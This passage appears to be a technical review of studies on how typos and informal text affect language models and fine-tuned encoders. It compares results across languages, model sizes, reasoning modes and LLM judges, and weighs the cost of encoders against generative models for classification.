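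The researchers tested Gemma 3 and Qwen3, both from 2025, and OLMo 2, from 2024 and 2025, in sizes from 1 to 13 billion parameters. The models were given three solved examples with each question instead of being fine-tuned. Typos did little harm in language inference, where Qwen3's accuracy barely changed at a typo rate of 10%. They did much more harm in maths, where Gemma 3's score fell from about 48 to 33 with typos in 40% of words, even though MulTypo doesn't change numbers.

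The table shows the relative drop at a rate of 10%, in per cent, averaged over the tasks available in each language.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Greek | −0.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| German | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| French | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| Arabic | 9.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 9.3 |
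| Russian | 11.9 | 4.7 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| Bengali | 10.6 | 17.5 | 5.9 | 11.3 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that English is consistently among the most robust languages, and that models cope better with the Latin alphabet and with languages that have plenty of training text. The averages fit this, except for Greek, but the results for individual models fit it less well. Qwen3's scores fell less in four other languages than in English. Gemma 3's English score even rose by 2%, which suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance.

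### Errors that people made

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, used misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. They looked for edits that changed a word by one character, and found 9,370 pairs of misspelled and correct words in English. They put the misspellings into test sentences, altering between 9% and 15% of the tokens.

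The researchers fine-tuned nine models, all now old, on clean text: multilingual BERT (2018), XLM-R (2019), five sizes of mT5 (2020), BLOOM (2022) and Falcon (2023). In English language inference, noise lowered multilingual BERT's accuracy by 10.6 points, from 82.6% to 71.9%. The loss for mT5 shrank from 10.2 points with 580 million parameters to 5.3 with 13 billion. On Snips, the set of requests to an automated assistant, every model lost less than one point on average.

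Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found mT5 the most robust model overall and suggest that its very large training collection is the main reason. However, their average overstates mT5's robustness because it includes a name-finding task that mT5 had hardly learned. On that task, the largest mT5 lost 1.9 points from an F1 of 45.2, while multilingual BERT lost 3.9 from 90.2, so both lost about 4% of their original score. The task also used artificial typos, since the Wikipedia list contained few names.

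Performance fell most in English in this study, the opposite of the MulTypo result. The noise may explain this, because the English inference test contained almost twice as many misspelled verbs as the German, Spanish and French ones. Some Wikipedia edits also swap one real word for another, such as "veut" for "veux" in French.

### Size

The clearest evidence for an effect of size comes from Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*. They tested four Llama models from 2024 on trivia questions altered in 15 ways, including typos, emojis, slang, repeated words and words translated into other languages. A program made each kind of alteration at two strengths, 4 and 16. For alterations to words, the strength is the maximum number of changes per question. The table gives the average accuracy.

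| Model | Clean | Strength 4 | Relative drop | Strength 16 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 33.8% | 19.2% | 43% | 7.8% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 54.9% | 38.4% | 30% | 18.9% | 66% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 69.1% | 51.9% | 25% | 28.3% | 59% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 72.8% | 70.6% | 3% | 50.3% | 31% |

The two largest models have similar scores on clean questions, but the milder noise reduced one model's accuracy by a quarter and barely affected the other's. They belong to the same generation, so they differ mainly in size.

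The study's main subject is compression, which stores each parameter in fewer bits to save memory. Compressing Llama 3 8B from 16 bits per parameter to 4 left its accuracy on altered questions about the same. The claim that compression makes models more robust is based on the quality of their uncertainty estimates, not on their accuracy. Ayadi and colleagues show the effects of emojis and slang only in charts, without exact figures.

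MulTypo gives more mixed support. At a typo rate of 10%, the relative drop in performance shrank from 9.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 3.7% in the largest, and from 9.5% to 4.3% in OLMo 2. In Qwen3, the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost 8.2%.

### Informal text in pre-training

A model trained on millions of misspelled posts should handle common mistakes better than random ones. Zhao and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on maths problems containing three kinds of typo. With 40% noise, it solved 42.7% of the problems with MulTypo's errors, 36.2% with the Wikipedia errors and 26.0% with errors generated without regard to keyboard layout.

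This fits the explanation, but MulTypo also leaves numbers intact, which may account for part of its lead. At a rate of 70%, the Wikipedia errors did more harm than the random ones in four of the five tasks. If familiarity with real mistakes helps the models, the random errors should have done more harm, unless the swapped words in the Wikipedia list outweighed that benefit.

OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English, lost the least performance in English. That suggests the amount of training text in a language matters, but it doesn't show whether the text has to be informal. None of these studies compared models that differed only in how much informal text they were trained on, so the evidence that informal text helps is indirect.

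Larger models may also be less easily disturbed by filler words. In Aluguvelly's experiment, expressions such as "deadass" lowered the small encoder ELECTRA's score by nearly nine points. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added "um" and "you know" to questions for larger models and found almost no effect. But these expressions are more ordinary, and the larger models had not been fine-tuned on a narrow collection of text that lacked them.

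### Room to reason

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them work out what a misspelled word means. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with this ability switched on and off. They altered one character in 10% of the words, by replacing it with one from a neighbouring key or swapping it with the next letter. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on four tests of reading, common sense and school maths.

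| Model | Year | Clean | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 2026 | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 2026 | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 2024 | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 |

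GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to neighbouring-key errors with reasoning and 9.3 without it. The GPT models answered samples of only 100 questions, so the size of this gap is uncertain, but there is no sign that reasoning protected the model. In most scenarios in *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), reasoning models were also less robust than other models when users or software tools gave them noisy information, though this noise is much broader than typos.

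The maths results exaggerate the weakness, because the program could also alter numbers. If "48" becomes "84", the problem has a different answer, and the model cannot work out the original number. Among problems that four of the open models had solved on clean text, swapping characters led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when it changed a number and 33% of the time otherwise.

The losses also depended heavily on the setup. Swapped letters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's maths score from 69.8% to 42.0% in the main experiment, but only from 69.4% to 68.2% in a later one with the same noise rate. Different samples or prompts may partly explain this discrepancy, but it still makes the exact figures hard to trust.

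Step-by-step reasoning can still help on noisy text. GPT-4o solved 42% of clean maths problems when it answered directly and 90% when it worked step by step. Swapped letters reduced its step-by-step score to 70%, still far above the 42% it scored on clean problems without reasoning. Asking a model to correct the text first is riskier. When Llama 3.1 8B did this in a reading test, its accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote the passages that contained the answers.

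### Noisy text and model judges

Researchers increasingly use language models as judges, for example to measure bias in a collection of texts. Ryu and colleagues gave four such judges 3,822 passages, each about a question that invites a stereotype, such as which of two employees "lacked the stamina". The judges classified each passage as favouring the first person, the second or neither. Choosing either person counted as a biased verdict.

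The table compares each judge's verdicts on clean passages with its verdicts on the same passages after a program added typos and informal spelling and removed punctuation and capitals. These changes altered 47% of tokens.

| Judge | Released | Verdicts that changed | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 12.3% | 288 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 6.3% | 178 | 19 |
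| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 2.1% | 28 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 12B | June 2026 | 1.8% | 36 | 22 |

Nearly 88% of Llama's verdicts stayed the same, but most of the others changed to "biased", raising the share of passages it labeled that way from 44.8% to 52.3%. A team using it to compare two forums could wrongly conclude that the one with more typos was more prejudiced. For GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, the numbers of changes in each direction were close enough that the difference could be chance.

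The study measures consistency, not accuracy, since nobody checked whether the original verdicts were right. Llama's 288 new biased verdicts may also not reflect bias. It chose the second person in 258 of them, and it had also favoured the second person on clean text, so it may default to the second option when noise makes the text hard to interpret.

Gemma 4 changed its answers slightly less often than GPT-5.4, although it is small enough to run on a single graphics card. Newer training methods may therefore matter as well as size.

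### When an encoder is still the better choice

In direct comparisons on real posts, fine-tuned encoders mostly beat generative models, though the generative models are often older ones. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (2026) uses tweets about ten disasters. BERTweet reached an F1 of 0.678 when trained on all the labelled tweets, while GPT-4o reached 0.641 with only instructions. With 50 labels, BERTweet scored 0.606, and with five, 0.423. A method that also learned from unlabelled tweets raised the 50-label score to 0.655, slightly above GPT-4o.

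*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) classifies how Reddit users respond to misinformation. RoBERTa averaged 0.62 and the smaller DistilBERT 0.59, and both beat every model prompted with instructions alone. *Psychologically Potent, Computationally Invisible* (2026) found that Chinese encoders could learn to recognise posts that make readers compare themselves with others, while prompted models, including the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, were unreliable.

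GPT-5.2, the newest generative model in these comparisons, had mixed results. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), it beat BERTweet at judging whether a sentence portrays someone as sociable. When the models judged competence, BERTweet had the highest accuracy and GPT-4o had the highest F1.

The encoders had an advantage in most of these tests because they learned the annotators' habits from labelled examples, while the generative models had to infer them from a description. The comparisons also score noisy and clean posts together, so they show which type of model labels the whole mixture better, but not which handles noise better.

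The difference in speed is much larger than the difference in accuracy. Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026), in *Best of Both Worlds*, sorted survey answers at Walmart into 16 classes. RoBERTa processed 10,000 answers in 12 minutes with an F1 of 96%, while GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, took six hours and scored 83%. At those speeds, a million answers would take 20 hours with RoBERTa and 25 days with GPT-3.5. Sending many requests at once would shorten the wait, but the user would still pay for every answer.

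GPT-3.5 is too old to tell us much about the accuracy of current models, but newer models also cost more than encoders. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, on film reviews, news and encyclopedia entries. The encoders scored about as well or better, and were between ten and a hundred times cheaper and faster.

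An encoder therefore remains the sensible choice for sorting large numbers of posts into fixed categories if someone can label at least several hundred examples, and preferably thousands. It can also run on a company's own computers, which matters if the posts are private. A generative model is better when there are only a handful of labelled examples or the categories keep changing.

Encoders and larger models also work well together. Mathur and colleagues reached an F1 of 97.5% by combining them, at 4.4% of the cost of using GPT-3.5 alone. An encoder gives a probability for each label, so an engineer can accept its high-probability labels and send only the remaining posts to a larger model.
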